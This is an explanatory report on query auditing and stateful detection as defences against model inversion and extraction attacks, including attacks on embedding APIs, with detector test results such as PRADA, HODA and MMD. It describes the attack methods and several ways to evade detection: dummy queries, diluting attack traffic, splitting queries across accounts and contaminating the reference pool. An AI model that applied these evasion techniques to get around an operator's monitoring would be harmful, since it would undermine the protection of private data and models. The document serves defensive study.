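# Query auditing and blocking as defences against model inversion, and whether they protect embedding models

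## What are inversion and extraction attacks, and why might watching queries stop them?

Query auditing is a defence that examines the requests people send to a machine-learning model. The model's operator compares a batch of requests with those from ordinary users and, if the batch looks abnormal, can block the accounts behind it or stop answering. The defence targets two kinds of attack. Model inversion reconstructs private data, such as a training example or a user's input, from a model's outputs. Model extraction copies the model itself. Both often take a great many requests, which the operator can examine for signs of an attack.

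The model usually runs on a company's servers, and customers reach it through an API (application programming interface). In each exchange, called a query, the customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and the server returns the model's output. The customer never receives the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. Security researchers call this black-box access. An attacker with white-box access has the parameters and can run the model on their own machine as often as they like, without the operator having any record of it.

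### Model inversion

The term "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes. Medical researchers had fitted a linear formula that predicts the dose from a patient's background and genetic variants. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) examined what such a formula reveals about the patients. Hospitals often keep the underlying patient records private, while the formulas appear in journals.

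Their attack works by trial. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's age, height, other medicines and stable warfarin dose, but not the patient's variant of the gene VKORC1, which has three possible forms. The attacker fills in each form in turn, computes the dose that the model would predict, and scores the guess:

score(v) = p(v) × err(y, f(v, k))

Here v is the guessed variant, p(v) is how common it is among patients, k stands for the known attributes, f is the model and y is the real dose. The term err measures how plausible a real dose of y is when the model predicts f(v, k). The attacker keeps the variant with the highest score.

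The attack beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage points (58% against 36%) and came within about five points of a model trained specifically to predict the gene. Most of that gain probably reflects a real medical relationship between dose and genes, which any good dosing formula would expose. The attack was also about four points more accurate for patients whose records were used to build the formula than for other patients. This smaller gap is more troubling because it means the formula leaks information about those particular people.

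An attacker cannot feasibly try every possibility when the missing item is a picture. A year later Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked face-recognition models that they had trained on photographs of 40 people. Given an image, such a model returns a confidence score for each name. The attacker knows only a name and starts from a blank image. The attacker computes the gradient, meaning how much the score for that name would change if each pixel got slightly lighter or darker, then shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The result is a blurry portrait. For the simplest of three models, skilled human judges who saw the portrait picked the right person out of a line-up nearly 95% of the time. The other two models gave worse portraits, but judges still identified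 the person far more often than chance.

Inversion of this kind produces images that resemble the training images without recovering them directly, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. When each class in the model is one person, this is still a privacy problem, because a typical image of the class is a likeness of that person.

The number of queries matters most for auditing, and it varies enormously even within the 2015 paper. With white-box access, the face attack needs no queries and took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model and about 21 minutes on a larger one. With black-box access, the attacker must estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and querying the model again. An image had about 10,304 pixels and each step took roughly two calls per pixel, or over 20,000 calls. At the step counts Fredrikson and colleagues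 recorded for the white-box runs, that is roughly 115,000 calls for the simplest model and over 60 million for the larger one. They estimated that the attack on the larger model would take at least 50 days.

The same paper describes attacks that needed two or four queries. These targeted decision trees (models that sort people by a sequence of yes-or-no tests) that customers had built from survey data and published on BigML, a commercial service. The attacker knew a respondent's other answers and tried the few possible values of one sensitive answer, such as whether the person had cheated on a partner. In the infidelity survey, the four-query attack found about a fifth of the people who had admitted cheating, and about 86% of the people it flagged were flagged correctly. In a second survey, about watching pornography, most of the people it flagged were flagged wrongly. Inversion with so few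 queries is sometimes unreliable, but four queries give an operator very little to find suspicious.

### Model extraction

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to copy a private model. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attackers usually query the model repeatedly, collect its answers, and use them as labels to train a separate model offline to behave like the original. When the target is a large language model, people usually call this distillation.

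An attacker can sometimes recover a model from its answers alone. If a model computes y = ax + bz + c, the query x = 0, z = 0 returns c. The query x = 1, z = 0 returns a + c, and x = 0, z = 1 returns b + c, so three queries are enough to work out a, b and c. Large neural networks are harder to recover exactly, and NIST describes the realistic goal as a model that differs from the original but performs about as well. It also lists ways to use fewer queries, such as active learning, in which the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the most informative inputs to try next.

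*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies inversion as a model-to-data attack and extraction as a model-to-model attack, and stresses that successful extraction can lead to inversion. In the face experiment, the black-box attack on the larger model would have needed tens of millions of calls. An attacker who first extracted a good enough copy could run the white-box attack on it in minutes, with no further calls. The operator could intervene only during the copying, when the queries might have nothing to do with the faces the attacker wants to recover.

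### Embeddings, and what an attacker may want from them

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar items get similar lists. The model that turns the item into the list is an embedding model, or encoder. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Three are enough for an invented example:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the first text |
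|---|---|---|
| The invoice is overdue | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| Payment has not arrived | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| The cat is asleep | (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.27 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. The first two sentences share hardly any words, yet their embeddings point in almost the same direction. This makes embeddings useful for search. A law firm can run every document through an encoder once and store the vectors. When somebody types a question, the firm embeds it and retrieves the documents with the nearest vectors.

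There are three different things to steal here.

One target is the text behind the stored vectors. In embedding inversion, an attacker who has obtained the law firm's vectors, but not its documents, tries to recover the words, or at least the meaning. The private text belongs to the law firm, but the encoder may belong to another company. Querying that encoder helps the attacker only to learn how it maps text to vectors or to check guesses, as the text-recovery method vec2text does. If the attacker runs the same encoder on their own machine, its provider receives no queries from the attack.

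An attacker may also want to learn what texts or images the provider used to train the encoder. This is the counterpart of the face attack, and the attacker has to extract the information from the encoder itself.

The remaining target is the encoder. The attacker sends it texts, collects the vectors and trains a copy, either to avoid paying for the original or to practise embedding inversion on the copy in private.

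Published advice often blurs these together, because "model inversion" has no settled meaning. MITRE uses the term for reconstructing training data from confidence scores. RAND's *Input Extraction*, a short guide from the US research institute, uses it for recovering what users typed or uploaded, and names embeddings as one route. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey of the field, define inversion as recovering training data or private characteristics that the model represents. The survey sorts black-box attacks by what the API returns: a full set of confidence scores, a bare label, or an internal representation such as an embedding. A bare label reveals the least, and attackers with weaker access generally need more queries or more outside knowledge. An embedding API returns the whole vector every time, because the vector is the product. This is a reason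 to expect that attacks on encoders can succeed with fewer queries than attacks on a classifier that returns only labels.

### Why watching queries might work

Auditing might stop these attacks because some attack traffic looks different from ordinary use. In the black-box face attack, the operator would receive tens of thousands of grey smudges, each differing from the last only by a tiny change to a pixel. A customer uploading their own photos would not send such a series. An extraction attack may send synthetic inputs spread evenly over everything the model can accept, whereas a real customer sends many inputs of the few kinds that their business produces.

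An operator can look for these attacks in two ways. The first is a query audit, which tests whether a set of queries, taken together, differs from what ordinary users send. PRADA, an early detector of extraction attacks, is an example. The set being tested is called the traffic window, and it may cover one account or many. The second is to look for follow-up queries, which an attacker chooses based on earlier answers and which are often small changes to an earlier query. Zhou and colleagues list this kind of adaptation first among their principles for designing inversion attacks, since it helps an attacker learn more from a limited number of queries. Operators can look for this pattern if they keep a record of past queries.

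Watching queries is appealing partly because honest customers still get the same answers, whereas defences that change the model or its outputs can make it less useful. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that no single patient's record has much effect on the model. Settings strong enough to stop the attack made the dosing worse, and in simulated clinical trials the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose by as much as 26% compared with ordinary fixed dosing. Making the outputs less precise sometimes does less harm, but customers who buy embeddings need the numbers to be good. In the 2015 experiments, rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 made the recovered faces unrecognisable, although the experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the rounding.

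Watching queries can stop these attacks only if the attacker's queries reach the defender and differ from normal use in a way that shows up in the window the defender examines.

Watching queries can fail against the warfarin attack because the queries may not reach the defender or may not look unusual. Anyone can compute a published formula at home without sending a query. If the formula is behind an API, the provider does see the queries, but the gene VKORC1 has only three possible combinations and the other gene, CYP2C9, has six. An attacker who knows everything else about the patient can therefore cover both genes with 18 queries, each describing a plausible patient, and a doctor exploring how genes affect the dose might send the same 18. The black-box face attack easily meets both conditions, since its queries reach the provider and look unusual. For an encoder, the answer depends on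 the attack. Copying a hosted encoder through its API necessarily sends queries to the provider, so the dispute is over whether they look unusual, but an attacker recovering text from stolen vectors may not need to send any.

### Who recommends it, and on what evidence

Several well-known bodies advise operators to limit or monitor queries. NIST recommends limiting user queries and detecting suspicious ones, but only against extraction. Against reconstruction of training data, it points to differential privacy. It says the query measures "should be used with caution" and that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them. It reports no test results for these measures.

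MITRE goes further in the July 2026 revision of its ATLAS catalogue, recommending limits on the number and rate of queries against both inversion and extraction. It advises applying the limits by user, API key, organisation or device, combining short-term rate limits with longer-term quotas, and watching for people who rotate accounts or spread requests around. MITRE also warns that limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline model. The entry lists no references, so readers cannot tell from it how much protection to expect. MITRE rates the maturity of extraction as "realized" and that of inversion only as "feasible".

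OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security, recommends rate limits, monitoring of use and special handling of unwanted series of inputs. OWASP's *Input threats* makes an exception where the attacker can use the same model or a similar one, which covers a lot of embedding inversion. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* connects uncontrolled querying with model theft. RAND's guide to input extraction, the one that mentions embeddings, is the outlier because it recommends neither query limits nor monitoring. In a separate table of security controls, RAND advises operators to restrict the model's interface to authorised users, and lists model stealing among the threats this addresses.

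A rate limit is cruder than an audit because it counts queries without examining them. A hypothetical cap of 10,000 queries a day would stretch the 60-million-call face attack to more than 16 years, effectively stopping it. But the 115,000-call version would finish in 12 days, and the four-call survey attack would not slow down at all. The cap would also restrict honest customers with large archives to embed. An audit is meant to be more selective by classifying the queries, but it will sometimes classify them wrongly.

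### How often an alarm is right

Two numbers describe how well such a test works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts or traffic windows it flags. The operator can't work out from these rates alone how likely a flagged account is to be an attacker, because that also depends on how rare attackers are.

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers, and an audit with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The audit flags 9 or 10 of the attackers and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. If the operator automatically blocks every flagged account, it cuts off about a hundred honest customers for each attacker.

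Better detection hardly helps, because even if an audit caught all 10 attackers, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall sharply. For half of the alarms to be right, the audit could flag only about one innocent account in 10,500. Repeated testing makes this harder. If the operator tests every account daily, and an innocent account has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, about 26% of innocent accounts will trigger at least one within 30 days. In practice, false alarms on the same account are not independent, since a customer with unusual but legitimate work will tend to trigger them repeatedly while most customers never do.

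A weak alarm can still be useful if the response is mild. An operator might use it to pick accounts for a second test, which can be much slower and more careful if it examines 1,000 accounts rather than 100,000. Blocking accounts on the first alarm requires a much more accurate test.

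## How does an audit of query distributions work, and how well does it detect attacks in tests?

Audits of query distributions differ mainly in what they measure. Researchers have built and tested them almost entirely against model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model. The detection rates below are therefore much weaker evidence of how well audits detect attempts to recover private data from a model.

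### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first detector of this kind for neural networks. It measures only how far apart the queries are, not what they depict. The distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to follow roughly the same pattern. They expected the distances between an attacker's images to differ from it, because many extraction attacks make new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount.

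Papernot and colleagues had published one such attack. The attacker starts with a few real images, trains a rough copy of the model on the model's outputs, and then shifts every pixel of each image up or down by a tenth of its full range, in whichever direction lowers the copy's confidence in the label. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, a shift of 0.1 in all 784 pixels puts each altered image at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original. A chart of the distances then has a tall spike in place of a bell curve.

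For each account, PRADA repeats these steps:

1. It takes the model's label for the new query and measures the distance to each stored query from the same account that got the same label. It keeps only the smallest distance.
2. It adds that smallest distance to a running list for the account.
3. It stores the query for later comparisons only if it lies far enough from those already stored. The cut-off is the mean minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances among the stored queries. This saves memory.
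4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, it drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates how well the rest fit a bell curve. A poor fit raises the alarm.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are fixed constants based on where sorted values from a bell curve are expected to fall. W lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the distances fit a bell curve well. Five distances are far too few for PRADA, but they show how W behaves. The distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give W = 0.99, while 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, which resemble an attacker's repeated step, give W = 0.55.

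The operator has to choose the threshold for W, and Juuti and colleagues suggest running the system on benign queries alone for a while, then using the highest threshold that causes no false alarms.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs, with 30 simulated benign customers who each sent 6,000 images. On the digit model, a threshold of 0.96 caught every attack with no false alarms. PRADA flagged the Papernot attack after 120 queries. The first 100 were the attacker's genuine starting images, so PRADA detected the attack after about 20 altered ones. An older attack by Tramèr and colleagues went undetected until 5,560 queries because it starts with 5,000 images made of random pixels. PRADA checks only whether the distances between images fit a bell curve, and the distances between random-pixel images fit one well,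 even though the images look nothing like handwritten digits. Juuti and colleagues also included streams of random pixels among their benign customers.

Attacks on the traffic-sign model were harder to detect. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms, but PRADA missed one of the attacks that Juuti and colleagues had designed themselves. That attack shifts pixels by about a quarter of their range, and the resulting distances resemble those between real photographs of traffic signs. With the threshold at 0.94, PRADA caught the attack after 440 queries and raised false alarms in only 0.1% of the 50-query chunks of benign traffic. That figure excludes a fairly realistic customer, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, which set off many false alarms at the same threshold. PRADA's headline result, that it detects "all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives",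 is accurate, but it doesn't cover the new attack that PRADA missed at 0.87.

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries whose distances fill in the missing parts of the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes roughly three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. Hiding 1,600 queries of the Papernot attack on the digit model would take 14,274 dummies. They consider these numbers lower bounds because they chose the distances without making images to match, and failed when they tried to make suitable images from random noise. Attackers can also split their queries among several accounts, since PRADA examines each account separately.

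### Why natural images are hard to catch

PRADA relies on attackers generating artificial queries. In an attack called Knockoff Nets, the attacker instead downloads ordinary photographs, sends them to the model and trains a copy on the answers. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) used this attack to copy a classifier that recognises 256 kinds of everyday object. The copy labelled 68.5% of test images correctly, compared with 74.6% for the original.

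Atli and colleagues then trained a filter to distinguish the provider's training images from those in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs that an attacker might use. The filter checks each query separately, so it is not strictly a query audit, but its results give a good idea of when natural images stand out.

| What the model recognises | Attacker's images caught | Legitimate images accepted |
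|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| Ten classes of small photographs | 96% | 96% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% |
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 63% | 56% |

The filter works well for a model with a narrow task, such as classifying eye scans, because few photographs in a general collection look like eye scans. Even so, it would refuse about seven of every 100 photographs that a birdwatcher uploaded to the bird model. For a model of everyday objects, the filter rejects 44% of legitimate images, too many for it to be useful, because ImageNet also consists of everyday objects.

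These tests also favoured the defender, because the attacker chose photographs without regard to the model's purpose. Atli and colleagues point out that a realistic attacker knows roughly what the model is for and can collect relevant pictures from search engines or data vendors. The filter performs worse as those pictures become more similar to the provider's training data, and in the worst case it does no better than random guessing. Atli and colleagues argue that this limit applies to every method that looks for queries from outside the training distribution.

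An audit of many queries has an advantage over a filter that checks each query separately, because differences too small to notice in one query can add up over a thousand. But if the attacker's queries have the same distribution as the customers', an audit of that distribution can't distinguish them.

### What later detectors measure instead

Most detectors published after PRADA try to catch both manufactured and natural queries by comparing an account's traffic with the provider's training data. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) object that Atli and colleagues' filter needs samples of the attacker's images, which a real operator would not have. The filter did about as well when the attack images came from a second public collection that it had never seen, which weakens this objection. Pal, Gupta and colleagues' detector, VarDetect, needs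 only the provider's data. It uses a neural network that compresses each image into 32 numbers and has learned to place training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. VarDetect then measures how far an account's last 100 queries, as a group, lie from the training images.

When Pal and colleagues blocked attackers at the first alarm, attackers who used unrelated photographs to copy a traffic-sign model made a copy that was 6.7% accurate, compared with 94.0% without blocking. Attackers who used altered images of genuine traffic signs still made a copy that was 54.1% accurate, presumably because they started with genuine images, which raise no alarm.

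SEAT, by Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), is closer to PRADA. It uses an encoder trained to recognise near-duplicate images and counts the suspiciously similar pairs within each account. This is suited to detecting attacks that keep altering the same images. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) note in *HODA* that it does nothing against an attacker who sends thousands of unrelated images.

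HODA, a detector, measures how hard each query is for the model. The provider saves snapshots of the model during training. An image is easy if even the early snapshots give it the same label as the finished model, and hard if the label settles only near the end. Most images from ordinary customers are easy, but very few attack images are. HODA builds a histogram of difficulty for each account and compares it with the histogram for normal images. With 11 snapshots, it caught every attack in its developers' main test after 100 queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. The provider has to run all 11 snapshots on every query.

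Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also ran PRADA and VarDetect on the same attacks. These are the detection rates for a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes:

| Detector | Queries examined | Altered images | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Photographs from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
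| HODA | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are public image collections. PRADA detects almost no attacks that use natural photographs, as its design would suggest. VarDetect's poor results at 100 queries are partly due to the threshold. VarDetect has no rule for setting one, so Sadeghzadeh and colleagues applied HODA's very strict rule, which kept false alarms below 0.2%.

There is a problem with most of these false-alarm rates. The simulated customers sent images from the same dataset that supplied the model's training images, and real customers are messier. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, are unusual in testing this. Their detector keeps a sliding window of each account's recent queries and sorts them by the label that the model gave. For each label, it compares the mean and spread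 of the queries' internal features with those of the training images. If there were only one feature, the distance would be

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The detector adds up the distances, giving more weight to labels with more queries. Because it measures distance separately for each label, it avoids flagging a customer just for sending pictures of only one kind of object, such as trucks.

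Mei and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of benign windows passed, then counted how many attack windows also passed. The model classified handwritten digits and the attacker sent pictures of clothing, which should be among the easiest attacks to detect. No attack windows passed when the customers' digits came from the model's own dataset, but 8.0% passed when the digits came from the US postal service, and 14.5% passed when those customers sent only three of the ten digits.

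The defence works well once it detects an attacker. In a separate test, the system answered suspicious queries with random labels, and the accuracy of a copy of a ten-class photograph model fell from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the same as guessing. The original model's accuracy for honest customers did not change.

Mei and colleagues' method rests on what they call a "fundamental assumption" that benign queries resemble the training data more than malicious ones do. They reason that someone with plenty of suitable data would have no need to steal a model. Atli and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, which seems more realistic. An attacker can collect photographs cheaply and use the model to get correct labels, which are otherwise expensive.

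### Moving from images to text

PRADA's statistical argument doesn't carry over well to language models, whose customers send sentences. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA unchanged to text queries. It flagged a slightly larger share of benign streams (51.6%) than of attack streams (49.0%). SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers, whereas in its original image tests it had flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts.

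The two detectors were designed to catch attack queries that are odd in a particular way, such as being too evenly spaced or including too many near-duplicates. But extraction queries in text are often ordinary Wikipedia sentences or medical questions, and they can be more or less varied than normal traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested versions that flag deviations in either direction, which increased PRADA's average detection rate by 30 percentage points.

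Their own detector turns each query into an embedding and tests whether the queries in a traffic window, taken together, are distributed differently from past benign traffic. It does not assume any particular form for that difference.

### How the MMD test works

The test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. VarDetect uses a version of it too. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings, k(x, y), which is close to 1 when they are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. For a benign reference batch x₁ … xₘ and an incoming window y₁ … yₙ, the formula is

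MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between queries in the reference batch, and the second is the average similarity between queries in the window. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and a window query. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the window's queries are about something else, their average similarity to the reference queries is low and the result is large.

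As a toy example, suppose an embedding is a single number and k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2). The reference batch has two queries, with embeddings 0 and 1.

| Window | Similarity within reference | Similarity within window | Similarity between them | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries at 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.74 | −0.3 |
| Queries at 3 and 4 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

The result can be slightly negative when the sets overlap, because the formula leaves out each query's similarity to itself. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Liu and colleagues average four versions of k, from a narrow one that detects fine differences to a wide one that detects broad ones.

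The way MMD scales with the share of attack queries explains much of the test results. If attack queries make up a share ρ of a window and the rest are benign, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. A 10% share therefore leaves one hundredth of the signal, and a 5% share leaves one four-hundredth. The random variation in MMD² between two benign batches is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries in them. So if an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the defender needs a window about four times as large to detect them equally well.

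### Setting the threshold without any attack data

The operator needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold. Liu and colleagues set aside 80% of the benign queries as a reference pool and drew 1,000 pairs of batches from it. The MMD² between the two batches in each pair reflects only chance differences, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of these values. The detector scores an incoming window by averaging its MMD² against 20 reference batches. The researchers used the remaining 20% of benign queries to measure false alarms.

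The detector flagged only 0.3% of benign windows, although a threshold at the 95th percentile would be expected to flag about 5%. The rate was lower because the detector averages 20 comparisons, and an average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%. With five batches, it was 0.3%.

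### How well it detected attacks

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack traffic and normal traffic. The attacks came from four published methods. One sends medical questions, another sends reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and the other two send text from Wikipedia or, in some versions, random words. The normal traffic was usually the kind of text the target model was built to handle, such as film reviews or news stories. Each window had 1,500 queries.

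The table shows the share of windows flagged, averaged over all 14 pairs. PRADA and SEAT are the adapted versions. The Mahalanobis method is a simpler test that averages the queries' distances from the centre of benign traffic.

| Detector | Benign windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
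| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD has by far the lowest false-alarm rate, and it is the best detector once attack queries reach 10% of traffic. The Mahalanobis method catches more of the windows where attacks make up 5% of queries, but it also flags about one benign window in seven. On the pair with hate-speech data, however, it flagged no benign windows and caught 99.3% of the windows with 5% attack queries, compared with 54.0% for MMD.

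At a 5% share, the detection rate averaged 59.0% but varied widely between attacks. MMD caught all of these windows when the attacker used the fixed template, which put the same wording in every attack query. It caught only 4.0% of them when the attacker sent Wikipedia text to a model that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. At a 10% share, MMD still missed this attack in about four windows out of ten. As Atli and colleagues' argument about images predicts, the detection rate depends on how closely the attacker's material resembles the customers'.

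The 0.3% false-alarm rate should also be treated with caution. It amounts to about six alarms in 2,100 benign windows, and many of those windows share queries, because 50 windows require 75,000 queries and several of the datasets hold far fewer. More importantly, Liu and colleagues drew each benign window at random from the same dataset as the reference pool. Real traffic changes over time, as they acknowledge. Real users also send similar queries at the same time, for example when a class of students gets the same assignment, and random draws remove this benign coordination. A service for the general public handles a wider mixture of requests than a set of film reviews. Only the medical pair used logs of real conversations with a chatbot. There the detector caught 46.7% of windows with a 5% share, and the results varied widely between repetitions.

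Even if the 0.3% false alarm rate is accurate, it is not always low enough. A hypothetical service that receives 15 million queries a day would have 10,000 windows and about 30 false alarms daily. If a window mixes many accounts, an alarm doesn't identify the one responsible, so the operator can't simply block an account, though a team could still investigate 30 alarms a day by hand.

### Smaller windows

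Large windows are essential for finding diluted attacks. Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five representative pairs:

| Window size | 5% attack | 10% attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 74.4% | 93.6% |

A window of 100 queries with a 5% attack share contains only five attack queries, too few to distinguish from random variation. When at least a quarter of the queries were attacks, the audit still flagged nearly all small windows. An operator who audits accounts one by one can therefore use a small window against a careless attacker. To catch a diluted attack, the operator must either wait for many more queries from the account or pool traffic from many accounts.

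VarDetect showed the same weakness in 2021. With its 100-query buffer and stricter threshold, it detected attacks on a clothing-image model when 15% of an account's queries were malicious, but missed them at 5%.

Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile improves detection a little. MMD's detection rate for a 5% share rose from 74.4% to 83.6% on the same five pairs, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from zero to 1.6%. That would mean 160 false alarms a day on the hypothetical service above.

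### Attackers who choose their queries to fit in

Liu and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers, both trying to copy a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One attacker penalised queries that would raise the MMD score. The other picked queries close to benign traffic.

| Attacker | Detection at a 5% share | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
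| Original | 84.0% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalises a high MMD score | 70.0% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Picks queries near benign traffic | 78.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

At a share of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window from all three. The attackers gained little, and their copy's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

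This result is encouraging for the defender, but it covers only one task and two fairly simple attack strategies. Both attackers selected their queries from Wikipedia text, which is not much like film reviews. An attacker who collected real film reviews would probably match benign traffic more closely and might also train a better copy of the model. Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers could search larger pools of text or paraphrase their queries to resemble benign traffic, and they present the detector as a baseline for monitoring, not as a complete defence.

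### When attack traffic gets into the reference data

The whole method assumes that the reference pool is clean. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the pool and set the threshold again:

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack flagged | 10% attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
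| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

(The first row differs slightly from the main results because it comes from a single run.)

In the last row, the detector's baseline for normal traffic includes 10% attack queries, so it passes every window with that same mixture and flags 94% of benign windows. It still catches pure attacks, but an operator would have to switch it off because of the false alarms.

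An attacker might not need to plan this. If someone has been slowly copying a model for months before the operator installs the audit, their queries are already in the logs the operator would use to build the reference pool. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from traffic that the operator has good reason to trust and controlling how new queries enter the pool. But ordinary traffic changes, so the operator has to keep adding new queries, and each update can add queries from a slow attack that the audit has missed.

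## How are abnormal follow-up queries recognised and blocked?

Follow-up queries are often near-copies of earlier ones, so stateful detection looks for them by storing recent queries and comparing each new query with those stored. It doesn't rely on a sample of normal traffic, which attack queries left in old logs could distort.

Researchers designed the best-known detectors of this kind to stop adversarial examples, not model inversion. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would barely notice, but enough to make a model give the wrong label. The test results below all come from adversarial-example attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about inversion.

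### Why the queries look alike

Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a dog that a model labels as a truck. In one version of an attack called NES, the attacker starts with a photo of a truck and gradually shifts it towards the photo of the dog while keeping the label "truck". The attacker needs the gradient to choose each shift, but the model returns only a label, so the attacker estimates the gradient by picking four points close to the current image, sending 50 slightly noisy copies of each, and counting how many the model still labels as a truck. At the attack's default settings, each step takes 200 queries and the noise changes each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range, and the next step starts from almost the same image.

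Other attacks search differently, but they also move in small steps and, because each answer reveals so little, test many points around the current one.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of adversarial examples to use this pattern. For each account, it works as follows:

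1. An encoder turns the new image into an embedding of 256 numbers.
2. The detector measures the distance from this embedding to every stored embedding from the same account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The provider can then clear the store and ban the account.

In symbols, the detector flags a query q when

(1/k) Σᵢ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖ < τ

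where E is the encoder, q₁ … qₖ are the k nearest stored queries, τ is the threshold and k is 50. A larger k allows a stricter threshold, but the detector can't raise an alarm until it has stored k queries. In the researchers' tests, the benefit levelled off at about 50.

The encoder matters because an attacker can easily evade a check based on pixel distance. Rotating a picture slightly changes nearly every pixel, although the picture looks the same. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images so that an image and its altered copy would have similar embeddings, while unrelated images would have dissimilar ones.

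They tested the detector on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attacker could open a new account after every ban, so the attacks eventually succeeded, and they measured the defence by how many accounts each attack used up. NES needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. The Boundary attack, which follows the line where the model's label changes, needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Both attacks triggered about one alarm every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a detector that waits for 50 stored queries.

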